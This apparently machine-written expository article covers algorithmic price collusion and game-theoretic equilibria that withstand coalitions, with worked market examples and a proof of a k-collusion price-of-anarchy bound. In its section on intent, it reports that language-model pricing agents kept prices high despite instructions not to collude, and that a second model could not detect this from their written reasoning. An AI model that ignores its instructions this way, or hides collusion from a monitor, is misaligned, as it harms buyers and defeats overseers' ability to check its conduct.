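# Collusion among automated sellers and bidders, and the equilibrium concepts that limit its harm

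## Pricing programs, markets and what counts as collusion

Economists and lawyers use the term algorithmic collusion for prices above the competitive level in markets where computer programs set the prices. In some cases, the programs carry out a price-fixing deal that their owners made beforehand. In others, each firm installed its program separately, seeking only more profit, and prices rose anyway. Buyers pay more in both cases. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers ways to work out when such prices can last and how large the losses are.

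### What the programs do and who runs them

A pricing program takes in data, such as rivals' prices, stock and past sales, and returns a price. The simplest programs follow a fixed rule, such as staying a penny below the cheapest rival. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a more complex kind that combines a pricing rule, which assigns a price to every situation the program can distinguish, with a learning algorithm, which changes the rule based on the profit it earned. The manager picks the measure of success and the type of program, but may have little idea which pricing rule will result. Bidding programs calculate a bid in an auction from an estimate of what the item is worth to their owner.

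Airlines, hotels and retailers have used algorithms to set prices for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that repricing programs are also common on Amazon Marketplace, where independent shops sell through Amazon's site, and that a substantial part of the competition there is between programs. Because firms seldom disclose how they price, the Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, studied job advertisements, counting those that met its criteria for an AI job and contained the word "pricing". The consultancy Deloitte ranked first among the advertisers, Johnson & Johnson second and General Motors fourteenth. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, which draws on the same source of job postings, finds that AI pricing jobs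 rose from 0.12% of all US pricing jobs in 2010 to 3% in 2025. These figures measure hiring, so they leave out small shops that rent a repricing tool by the month.

Buyers can delegate to programs too. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale between a seller's program and a buyer's program that searches, negotiates, and accepts or refuses offers.

### Two small markets

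Two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or low price at the same time. Each cell below gives A's profit, then B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **A prices low** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. If B prices high, A earns 1 with the low price and 0.6 with the high one. If B prices low, A earns 0.2 with the low price and nothing with the high one. The low price is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so in the only Nash equilibrium both price low and earn 0.2 each.

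The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026). The paper shows that if a mediator draws the two prices from a joint lottery, at least one seller has a reason to depart from it unless the lottery always selects low prices for both. But low prices for both are stable only against sellers who act alone. If A and B form a coalition, meaning a group of players who choose their actions together, they can triple their profits through a joint deviation in which both switch to the high price at once. Game theorists have therefore defined equilibria that must withstand deviations by groups as well as by individuals.

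The second market has any number n of sellers, who choose quantities instead of prices. It is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus total output. If a seller produces q and its rivals together produce R, its profit is q(1 − R − q). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives 1 − R − 2q = 0, or q = 1 − R − q. The right-hand side is the market price, so every seller produces the same amount, equal to the price, and q = 1 − nq. Each seller's output is therefore 1/(n + 1), the price is also 1/(n + 1), and each seller's profit is 1/(n + 1)².

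The price is 0.5, the monopoly price, with one seller and 1/11, about 0.091, with ten. Buyers' gain from the market, called their surplus, is the most they would have paid for each unit minus the price, added up over all the units they buy. Here it is the area of a triangle whose base and height both equal total output Q, so the surplus is Q²/2.

| | Ten sellers, Nash equilibrium | Monopoly, or ten sellers acting as one |
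|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| Total output | 0.909 | 0.5 |
| Sellers' joint profit | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| Profit plus surplus | 0.496 | 0.375 |

If the ten sellers manage to act as one, they gain 0.167 in total and buyers lose 0.288. The difference, 0.121, is the value lost from sales that no longer take place. Such a cartel is hard to hold together because each member can earn more by breaking ranks. Each would produce 0.05 and earn 0.025 in the cartel, but if the other nine held back, a member could earn the most by producing 0.275. It would then earn about 0.076, three times its cartel share.

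In price-setting competition, named after Cournot's critic Joseph Bertrand, sellers set prices and serve whoever comes. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version with two sellers, whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and no costs. Buyers take 6 units minus the lowest price, all of them from the cheaper seller, and a tie splits the sales. If both charge 3, each earns 4.5, but a seller that drops to 2 earns 8. Undercutting stays profitable until both charge 1 and earn 2.5 each, which is a Nash equilibrium. Both charging 0 is another, with no profit. With finer price steps, the price falls almost to cost, even with only two sellers. Most simulations make the products slightly different, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers and the equilibrium price stays above cost. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents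 Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, assigns Cournot's model to goods that firms must produce long in advance, and Bertrand's to markets where capacity can follow demand.

The price of anarchy measures what players lose by acting separately. It is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. In the two-seller pricing game it is 1.2/0.4, or 3. Some works invert the fraction. The guarantees in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) are lower bounds on equilibrium welfare as a share of the optimum, so a share of one third corresponds to a price of anarchy of 3. For the Cournot sellers the ratio is (n + 1)²/4n, which is about 3.03 for ten sellers and grows without limit as more enter. By this measure, a market looks worse as it becomes more competitive, because the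 total includes only the sellers' profits. If the total also includes the buyers' surplus, the best achievable value is 0.5, the equilibrium with ten sellers yields 0.496, and the ratio falls to 1.01.

### Four things that go by the name of collusion

Suppose an observer sees both sellers in the pricing game charge the high price round after round. Either would earn 1 instead of 0.6 by charging the low price. Why does neither do so?

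Sellers may reach the high price through an enforceable joint deviation, in which they move to it together and neither can go back, for example because they have merged or because a contract or software holds them to it. The CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. This kind of enforcement varies in strength, since either seller could presumably have switched the software off.

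Sellers may also keep prices high because they fear retaliation. An undercutter gains 0.4 once and then loses 0.4 in every later round in which its rival answers with the low price, so a seller that cares enough about later rounds keeps its price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers' reactions to one another hold prices above the Nash equilibrium of the market played once, without communication or agreement. Harrington reserves the word collusion for strategies of this type, which reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it, whether or not the firms ever talked. High prices alone do not qualify in his account, since firms could get them by lobbying the government for a price floor. Malfunctions can also cause high prices. In 2011 two simple programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other's price, ended up offering a biology textbook for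 $24 million (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

A third explanation for high prices is that the programs never discover the gain from undercutting. Q-learning, the method used in most of the simulations, keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each situation and corrects an estimate only after the program has charged that price. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, study the case where two such programs both charge the high price throughout their experimental phase. Neither tries undercutting, so neither learns that it pays, and the high price stays when the experiments stop. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability and gives an explicit lower bound. The programs can also get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The high-price outcome is often called "spurious" collusion, and Chica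 and colleagues show that simply repeating a high price in this way is generally not a Nash equilibrium. Simulations have also found high prices among programs that have no memory of past prices and so cannot retaliate. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, report that this effect disappears when the programs change their prices at different times. They also point to an older example of sellers missing the gain from undercutting, in which firms estimate demand as though they had no rivals and tend to price too high.

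Finally, both sellers may take advice from the same source. An adviser that sees both firms' data and aims to maximize their joint profit will recommend the high price to each, and the firms need not communicate with each other. But sharing an adviser does not by itself explain why neither seller undercuts. If the sellers let the adviser set their prices, it is in effect one player setting two prices, and the arrangement amounts to an enforceable joint deviation. If the adviser only recommends prices, each seller could still undercut and earn the extra 0.4, so something else must deter them.

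The CMA also uses four scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. They are a classic cartel that uses algorithms as tools, a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement around a common algorithm or data pool, programs that react predictably to rivals, and autonomous systems that arrive at coordination on their own. The scenarios are classified by the role people played, which is what a regulator has to establish. They don't specify whether an autonomous system keeps its price high because rivals would retaliate against a cut or because it has never tested a lower price. This difference matters in game theory because prices sustained by the threat of retaliation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated market, so theorems about equilibria apply to them. If prices are high only because the programs haven't tested lower ones, they usually aren't an equilibrium and can fall once a program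 happens to try a lower price that is more profitable.

### Cases that strain the categories

Two firms might buy the same pricing program, with copies that never communicate. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* examines whether decisions delegated to the same AI can count as independent. A capable program might reason that the other copy will make the same choice it does. It would then compare only two outcomes in the payoff table, 0.6 each if both price high and 0.2 each if both price low, and price high. Hammond and colleagues describe this reasoning, which some decision theorists defend as rational between near-identical agents. It fits none of the four explanations. It involves no threat or agreement, and it doesn't depend on ignorance, since the program may know that a lone undercutter would earn 1.

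Carissimo and colleagues study the people who configure the programs. They let two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor (the weight on future profit) for a Q-learning program, and simulated all million combinations. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, there was a single equilibrium, with identical settings and prices only slightly above the competitive level. Among the combinations where neither side could gain more without the other losing, the highly collusive ones all paired different settings. They conclude that high prices require designers to tune their programs jointly, which would make the collusion explicit. This conclusion depends on their averaging profit over all 40,000 rounds, which includes the profit lost to experimenting, whereas much earlier work judged programs only by where they ended up. It is still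 useful to ask who chose the settings for the twins. If one vendor configured both copies, the firms are close to having a shared adviser, even if no data pass between them.

It can also be hard to distinguish programs that keep prices high to avoid punishment from programs that have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a more modern type of learning program in a two-seller Bertrand market. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where high prices lacked that support, a price cut was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent. Such a program has technically failed to learn, but it forgoes almost no profit, and a firm watching its own profits would probably never notice.

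The most awkward case is one in which high prices are stable without any threat. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports on work by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues. One seller uses a learning rule that guarantees it could not have done better in hindsight by consistently swapping one price for another. The other picks its price at random each round, using fixed odds that favour very high prices, and never reacts to the first. The learner's prices drift upwards, the random pricer profits by occasionally undercutting them, and buyers pay a lot. Neither seller would gain by switching algorithms, so the pair is in equilibrium in the choice of programs, though not in the choice of prices. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denies that this is collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing,"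 he told the magazine, and a single player must have some way of not taking part. That is a reasonable use of the word, but buyers pay the same prices whether or not it is called collusion.

### Where the usual definitions fit badly

Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition of collusion and use the term in a general sense, to mean secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. Both descriptions fit a cartel of managers but are hard to apply to pricing programs.

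Secrecy is the easiest part of a definition of collusion to drop, because online prices are public and anyone can see a program retaliate. The reason for a price stays hidden, but often because nobody can work it out from the program rather than because someone concealed it. It is also doubtful that the programs break a rule, as the second definition specifies, since no rule requires low prices. As Harrington reads it, US antitrust law forbids the process of reaching an agreement, but not the high price or the reward-and-punishment scheme that supports it.

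Intent is harder to establish. A table of estimated values has no intent in the ordinary sense, and the firm using it may have intended to compete. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices up even when told not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or fierce competition, and a second language model could not tell which from the agents' written reasoning. In these cases, a court would not have found evidence of intent to collude in either the firm's instructions or the agents' written reasoning.

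Communication separates explicit from tacit collusion, but it is a less useful test for programs, for a related reason. Hammond and colleagues observe that two programs' choices can move together without any messages between them because the programs share a common cause, such as the same training. Shared origins also make it hard to count the parties. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost. Applying a definition that requires several parties, or a theorem about coalitions of up to a given size, then requires deciding whether two copies count as one player or two.

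Whether collusion is mutually beneficial depends on whose benefit is measured and what it is compared with. At the high price, both sellers in the pricing game earn more than in equilibrium, but each earns less than it could by undercutting the other. A coalition that maximizes its total payoff may also leave a member worse off unless the others compensate it. Hammond and colleagues also count as collusion cases where the agents' interests never conflicted, so they had no temptation to defect, and only people outside the group wanted them not to cooperate.

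Of the elements of collusion, the existence of a victim applies most readily to programs, because harm to buyers does not depend on what goes on inside a program. Measuring that harm requires a baseline. Two Cournot sellers in Nash equilibrium charge 1/3 and leave buyers a surplus of 0.222, far below the 0.413 that ten sellers would leave them, even though the two have not colluded. The loss from collusion in that market is the further drop from 0.222 to 0.125 when the two sellers act as one. In both small markets, the players are sellers and the payoffs are profits, so the buyers' loss appears in no equilibrium condition unless someone adds it.

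## Equilibria that withstand groups as well as individuals

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Low prices are therefore an equilibrium in the two-seller pricing game, even though the sellers would gain by raising them together. Several stricter conditions also cover joint deviations. They differ in which members of a coalition must gain for it to deviate, and in what keeps the members to the plan afterwards.

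### How much a coalition must gain

Let an outcome a be a choice of action by every player, and let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff (the expected payoff if players randomize). A coalition C can reach another outcome a′ if a′ differs from a only in the actions of C's members. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong Nash equilibrium as an outcome a from which no coalition can reach an a′ with uᵢ(a′) > uᵢ(a) for every member i. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. All the players together also form a coalition, so no other outcome is better for everyone.

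Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, note that large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate, which is a reason to consider only coalitions of up to k players. Aumann's condition with this limit is called k-strong equilibrium. Two related conditions use the same limit but define a gain differently.

| Condition on the outcome a | What must hold for every coalition C of up to k players and every a′ it can reach |
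|---|---|
| k-strong equilibrium | uᵢ(a′) ≤ uᵢ(a) for at least one member i |
| Version with side payments | Σuᵢ(a′) ≤ Σuᵢ(a), summing over the members of C |
| Strict k-resilience | uᵢ(a′) ≤ uᵢ(a) for every member i |

With k = 1, all three are the same as Nash equilibrium. The version with side payments, also called sum-strong equilibrium or k-collusion equilibrium, assumes that members can compensate one another, so a coalition deviates whenever doing so raises its members' total payoff. Strict k-resilience requires that no coalition can benefit any of its members by deviating, even if the other members lose. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, justify this requirement with networks where one player has hijacked other players' machines or can threaten their owners.

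Papers use "k-resilient" differently. Abraham and his co-authors use it for k-strong equilibrium, with the addition that coalition members may share private information and talk during play. They call the strict condition "strongly k-resilient". *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) uses "k-resiliency" for the strict condition.

Strict k-resilience implies the version with side payments, because a group's total payoff cannot rise unless some member's does. The version with side payments implies k-strong equilibrium, because the total would rise if every member gained. The converse of each implication is false. In the game of Chicken, two players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The outcome with payoffs 7 and 2 is a strong equilibrium, since the player with 7 cannot do better. But the pair could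 raise its total from 9 to 12 by both giving way, so the two players would deviate together if side payments were possible.

A network game from Taweel and colleagues shows how the other two conditions differ. Every device gains 2 if at least one of them forwards a message, but forwarding reduces a device's payoff by 1. When exactly one device forwards, no coalition can raise its total payoff. The forwarder could still gain 1 by swapping roles with another device, which would lose 1, so the outcome is not strictly 2-resilient.

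A higher k makes each condition harder to meet. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) describes how the set of equilibria shrinks as k grows and may be empty beyond some value of k.

### Why the pricing game has no strong equilibrium

In the pricing game, no equilibrium survives once two sellers can deviate together (k = 2). A seller acting alone always does better with the low price, which rules out every outcome in which someone charges the high price, even occasionally. The only outcome left is "both low", and the pair would abandon it for "both high". A theorem that limits the losses in strong equilibria therefore puts no limit on losses in this market, because the market has no strong equilibria.

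Even determining whether a game has a strong equilibrium can be hard. Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that this question is NP-complete for symmetric two-player games, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

A mediator sometimes helps players reach an equilibrium that withstands groups. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider a mediator who draws an outcome from a publicly known lottery and privately tells each player which action to take. Members of a coalition may pool their instructions and replace them with a plan of their own. The lottery is a strong correlated equilibrium if no coalition has a plan that raises every member's expected payoff.

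Their example is a three-player version of matching pennies in which each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. When all three choose independently at random, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, and they could break even by both choosing heads. The game's other Nash equilibria fail in a similar way. But if players 1 and 2 both follow a coin toss that player 3 can't see, while player 3 still chooses at random, everyone breaks even on average and no coalition can improve on that. The pricing game has no such solution, because a seller always gains by ignoring an instruction to price high.

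### Gains for deviators and losses for bystanders

All these conditions concern what the deviators gain, so they don't limit the harm to everyone else. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which n agents sit at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k, even in the strict sense. Yet a single agent who leaves, through error or for some private reason, leaves all the others with nothing.

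Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced a condition that rules out this danger in 2006. An outcome a is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off by deviating. Formally, uⱼ(a′) ≥ uⱼ(a) for every such group T, every a′ that T can reach, and every player j outside T. Immunity neither implies nor follows from resilience, which requires that deviators not gain. The bargaining outcome is not even 1-immune.

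A (k,t)-robust outcome combines the two. It is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can make all its members better off by deviating, however a separate group of up to t players deviates. A (1,0)-robust outcome is a Nash equilibrium. According to Halpern, outcomes with stronger robustness often don't exist.

Another of Halpern's games shows that even a strong equilibrium can be bad for most players. Each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Halpern uses the game to show that when all choose 0, any pair can gain by switching to 1. But the resulting outcome is itself a strong equilibrium. The two already have the highest payoff in the game, so they won't join another deviation, and the others can't gain without them. With ten players, the pair's switch reduces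 the total payoff from 10 to 4.

In the pricing game, "both low" is 1-immune, since a seller's profit rises from 0.2 to 1 if its rival raises its price. It is also 2-immune, but only because a coalition of both sellers has no other player to harm. If we add the buyers as a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is their surplus, "both low" is no longer 2-immune, because the sellers can hurt the buyers by raising their prices together.

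Immunity is too demanding to be a useful protection for buyers, however. It covers every deviation, including unprofitable ones, so it fails in most markets because sellers could stop selling. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) uses a looser version in which bystanders may lose up to an amount r, but to allow for sellers refusing to sell, r would have to be as large as the buyers' entire surplus. Buyers mainly need to know how much they would lose from the deviations that sellers have a reason to make.

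### Deviations that would themselves be undercut

Strong equilibrium rules out "both low" because the sellers could move to the high price together. But each would then want to undercut the other. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. In that setting, a joint deviation should count only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no part of the coalition would go on to abandon it. Moreno and Wooders spell out the definition recursively, beginning with the smallest coalitions:

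1. Every deviation by a single player is self-enforcing.
2. A deviation from a to a′ by a larger coalition C is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within C has a self-enforcing deviation from a′ that makes all of its own members better off.
3. The outcome a is coalition-proof if no coalition, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing deviation from a that makes all its members better off.

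Testing a deviation by a pair therefore means checking what each member would do alone. For three players, it means checking what each player and each pair among them would do, and so on for larger groups.

"Both low" passes this test. Neither seller gains by deviating alone. The pair gains by moving to "both high", but A could then raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 by undercutting. A's deviation counts as self-enforcing because A acts alone, so the pair's deviation is not self-enforcing. Agreeing on a lottery fails for the same reason, because a seller who is sometimes told to price high would do better to disobey. More generally, Moreno and Wooders prove that if repeatedly deleting actions that are always worse than some alternative leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to Cournot sellers,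 among others.

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, since it has no profitable joint deviations, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When the limit k on coalition size is below the number of players, k-strong and coalition-proof equilibrium don't imply each other. "Both low" in a market with a third, inactive player is coalition-proof but not 2-strong. A 2-strong outcome may also fail to be coalition-proof, because three players can move together to a stable outcome that they all prefer.

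### Three players who cannot settle

With two players and a mediator, a coalition-proof outcome always exists. With three it may not, as Moreno and Wooders show with a game they take from Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg. The game amounts to choosing a partner. Each of three players names one of the other two, and if two players name each other, they share 5 and the third gets nothing. If no two name each other, all get nothing. The shares depend on who pairs up:

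| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 have paired up. Player 2 can get 3 instead of 2 by pairing with player 3, who then gets 2 instead of nothing. Neither would leave the new pair, because player 2 has the highest payoff available and player 3 would end up alone if it named player 1, who is still naming player 2. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, and the same argument applies to the other two pairs. If nobody has a partner, each player is naming someone who names the third player, and any one of them can form a pair by switching. So no fixed set of choices is coalition-proof.

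Some pair can break any agreement, even one that uses a lottery. The payoffs never add up to more than 5, so the worst-off player, say player 1, expects at most 5/3. Players 1 and 3 can name each other and get 2 and 3. Both gain, because player 3 could already have been getting 3 only if player 2 always got nothing, and then player 2 would have been the worst off. Player 3 has no reason to leave the new pair. Player 1 could name player 2 instead, hoping to get 3, but could have done that under the original agreement with the same chance of success. If that agreement was an equilibrium, the switch is worth at most 5/3, which is less than 2, so player 1 stays.

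Procurement settings can also lack a coalition-proof equilibrium. *Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* (2014) gives an example in which any two of three identical contractors could carry out a project with a budget of 5. When no such equilibrium exists, Liu and colleagues look for the outcome that minimizes the largest average gain available to any coalition. This outcome always exists.

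### What the definitions assume

Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium make opposite assumptions about commitment. Strong equilibrium rejects an outcome whenever the members of a coalition could all gain by deviating together, which makes sense only if they would stick to the deviation. Coalition-proof equilibrium assumes that nothing binds them to it, which seems closer to the truth for two rival shops. But if the shops have merged, or have given the same software control of their prices, neither can undercut the other. The coalition-proofness of "both low" then doesn't protect their buyers.

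Coalition-proofness also restricts who can make deals after a deviation. *Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* describes players leaving a room one by one. Once players leave, they can no longer change their strategies, but those still inside can keep making new plans. A member therefore cannot abandon a coalition to team up with an outsider, though a dissatisfied cartel member might want to.

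Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, calls such restrictions debatable and constructs a three-player game in which coalition-proofness gives a strange answer. Each player has three strategies, and in the only coalition-proof equilibrium, all of them play their third. Everyone would be better off if they all kept to their first two strategies, however they played them. But that part of the game contains no coalition-proof outcome, so no joint move into it counts as self-enforcing. The players end up with a bad outcome because they can't agree on a particular better one. Ambrus proposes allowing coalitions to agree on which strategies to avoid, without agreeing on exactly what to play. His procedure always leaves at least one outcome, and often many.

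Communication between players also affects which equilibria are coalition-proof. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If each enters with probability one half, each expects to lose 0.5. This equilibrium is coalition-proof as long as the firms randomize separately. But if they can first make nonbinding announcements of their intentions, they can cut the expected loss to about 0.31, so the original equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof. Matching pennies showed the opposite effect, since a shared coin created a stable outcome where there had been none.

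Abraham and colleagues show that if a mediator can bring about a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, the players can reproduce it through private conversation alone whenever the number of players, n, is greater than 3k + 3t. So if firms can still talk to each other, removing their common adviser from a market may not remove the coordination it made possible.

Finally, these definitions keep outsiders' actions fixed. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, point out that this is an assumption and that other responses could be specified. The assumption makes a large difference in the Cournot market with ten sellers. Suppose two of them cut their combined output from 2/11 to 3/22, the most profitable amount for the pair if the other eight don't react. Their joint profit rises from 0.0165 to 0.0186. But the other eight now have a reason to produce more. If the market settles into a new equilibrium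 in which the pair acts as one seller among nine, the pair earns only 0.01. The cut therefore counts as a profitable deviation even though it would leave the pair worse off once rivals had adjusted. Keeping outsiders' actions fixed is reasonable for a single sealed bid but doubtful for shops whose programs monitor each other all day.

### Groups that exist from the start

Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018), in *Collusion constrained equilibrium*, start from groups that already exist, such as an industry lobby, and assign each player to exactly one. A group can coordinate its members but cannot force them. Given what the other groups do, it therefore chooses the plan it likes best among those that no member would gain by abandoning alone. If A and B in the pricing game form a group, the only such plan is "both low", so the group does not change the outcome.

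In other games, letting each group choose its best plan may produce no equilibrium at all. In their example, players 1 and 2 form a group and player 3 is independent. Each player chooses C or D, with these payoffs:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | If player 3 chooses C | If player 3 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose C | 6 each; player 3 gets 5 | 10 each; player 3 gets 0 |
| One chooses C, the other D | 0 for C, 8 for D; player 3 gets 0 | 0 for C, 8 for D; player 3 gets 5 |
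| Both choose D | 2 each; player 3 gets 0 | 2 each; player 3 gets 5 |

Let p be the probability that player 3 chooses C. If players 1 and 2 both choose C, each expects 6 + 4(1 − p), but either one could get 8 by switching to D. The two can therefore sustain C as a group only if p is at most 1/2. But when they play C, player 3 prefers C, so p rises to 1 and the group can no longer sustain C. The group switches to D, player 3 does the same, and p drops to 0. The group can then sustain C again, and the cycle repeats.

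The trouble comes from the sudden jump at p = 1/2. Dutta and colleagues argue that no real group knows p that precisely. If p were 0.499, its members might sometimes conclude that C was unsafe and choose D by mistake. Their model therefore lets a group at such a threshold mix its best plan with a safer one. They calculate the best payoff the group could secure if its beliefs about the other players were slightly wrong, and take the worst case as the error shrinks to zero. The group may then use any plan that its members would stick to and that gives it at least this payoff. They call the result a collusion constrained equilibrium and prove that one always exists when the numbers of players and actions are finite.

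In the example, player 3 chooses C half the time, and players 1 and 2 coordinate to play "both C" half the time and "both D" otherwise. Players 1 and 2 get 5 each, and player 3 gets 2.5. Without collusion, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which all three randomize separately, player 3 still gets 2.5, and players 1 and 2 get 6.25 each. Players 1 and 2 would therefore like to promise player 3 that they won't collude. But player 3 has no reason to believe them, because after promising, they could meet again on their own and agree to play C together.

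This approach requires knowing in advance who belongs to which group, which a competition authority often doesn't know when it opens a case. The answer also depends on how well a group can discipline its members. Dutta and colleagues consider groups that can pay to enforce plans their members would otherwise abandon. If enforcement costs nothing, a group acts as a single player, and A and B charge the high price.

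## The k-collusion equilibrium and the loss it permits

An outcome that no coalition wants to leave can still give the players a lower total payoff than the best they could reach. The shortfall depends on the game and on k, the size of the largest coalition considered. The most exact result is for the k-collusion equilibrium, in which no coalition of up to k players can raise its members' total payoff.

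### Providers who pick posted jobs

The model in *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (de Jong and Uetz, 2017) is intended for applications such as cloud computing, local energy production, and car rental. On a car rental site, owners pick requests from a posted list, and each request goes to one owner.

In the model, n providers face a finite list of jobs. Job j is worth wⱼ to whichever provider takes it. Each provider can handle only certain sets of jobs, and if it can handle a set, it can handle any subset of it. Provider i chooses a set Sᵢ and earns w(Sᵢ), the total worth of the jobs in it. If two providers choose the same job, both get a payoff of minus infinity, so no provider tries to take a job that another holds.

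Suppose there are two jobs, each worth 1. Provider 1 can do either job but not both, and provider 2 can do only job 2. If provider 1 takes job 2, provider 2 has nothing to do and job 1 stays undone. Provider 1 wouldn't gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the total value is 1 when it could be 2. A coalition of the two would move provider 1 to job 1.

De Jong and Uetz also allow for players who miss some of their opportunities. Let K be a coalition of up to k providers, and let w(S_K) be the worth of the jobs its members now hold. The outcome is an α-approximate k-collusion equilibrium if, for every such K,

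w(T) ≤ α · w(S_K)

for every set of jobs T that the members could divide among themselves without touching a job held by an outsider. With α = 1, no coalition can gain at all. With α = 1.2, a coalition may be overlooking a gain of up to 20%. The allowance is realistic because finding the best set of jobs can be NP-hard, even for a provider with one machine, when jobs have different lengths, start times and deadlines.

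A deviating coalition in this game can only take free jobs or reshuffle its own, so outsiders keep exactly what they had. Any gain to the coalition raises the total by the same amount. The outcome with the highest total is therefore a k-collusion equilibrium for every k, so one always exists. A larger k can only remove bad equilibria.

### The limit and its proof

De Jong and Uetz prove that the worst possible ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total, the k-collusion price of anarchy, is

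α + (n − k)/(n − 1).

Comparing an equilibrium S with a best outcome shows why the ratio can't be higher. The jobs that providers do in the best outcome fall into three groups, according to who holds them in S. Let F be the worth of the free jobs, which nobody holds; H the worth of the jobs held by the same provider as in the best outcome; and M the worth of the misplaced jobs, which a different provider holds. The best total is F + H + M.

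1. Take any coalition K of exactly k providers. Its members could drop everything and take the jobs they would have in the best outcome, as far as those jobs are free or in the hands of other members. Each member can handle its share, because that share is part of a set it handles in the best outcome. Since S is an equilibrium, these jobs are worth at most α · w(S_K).
2. Write down this inequality for every coalition of size k and add them all up. Each provider belongs to the same number of coalitions, b. The right-hand sides therefore add up to αb · w(S), and each free or correctly placed job counts b times on the left.
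3. A misplaced job counts only when K contains both its present holder and its right provider. Of the b coalitions that contain the holder, a fraction (k − 1)/(n − 1) also contain the right provider. Dividing the whole sum by b gives F + H + M(k − 1)/(n − 1) ≤ α · w(S).
4. Add M(n − k)/(n − 1) to both sides. The two fractions of M add up to 1, so the left side becomes the best total, which is therefore at most α · w(S) + M(n − k)/(n − 1).
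5. Providers hold all the misplaced jobs in S, so M is at most w(S). The best total is therefore at most α + (n − k)/(n − 1) times w(S).

De Jong and Uetz state the theorem correctly, but the last lines of their proof attach α to both terms, which would give a weaker limit whenever α is above 1.

The proof also shows where the loss comes from. Any provider can pick up a free job that suits it, but only a coalition containing both providers involved can correct a misplaced one. In a large market, a small coalition rarely contains the right pair. With α = 1, the limits are:

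| Largest coalition, k | 10 providers | 100 providers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
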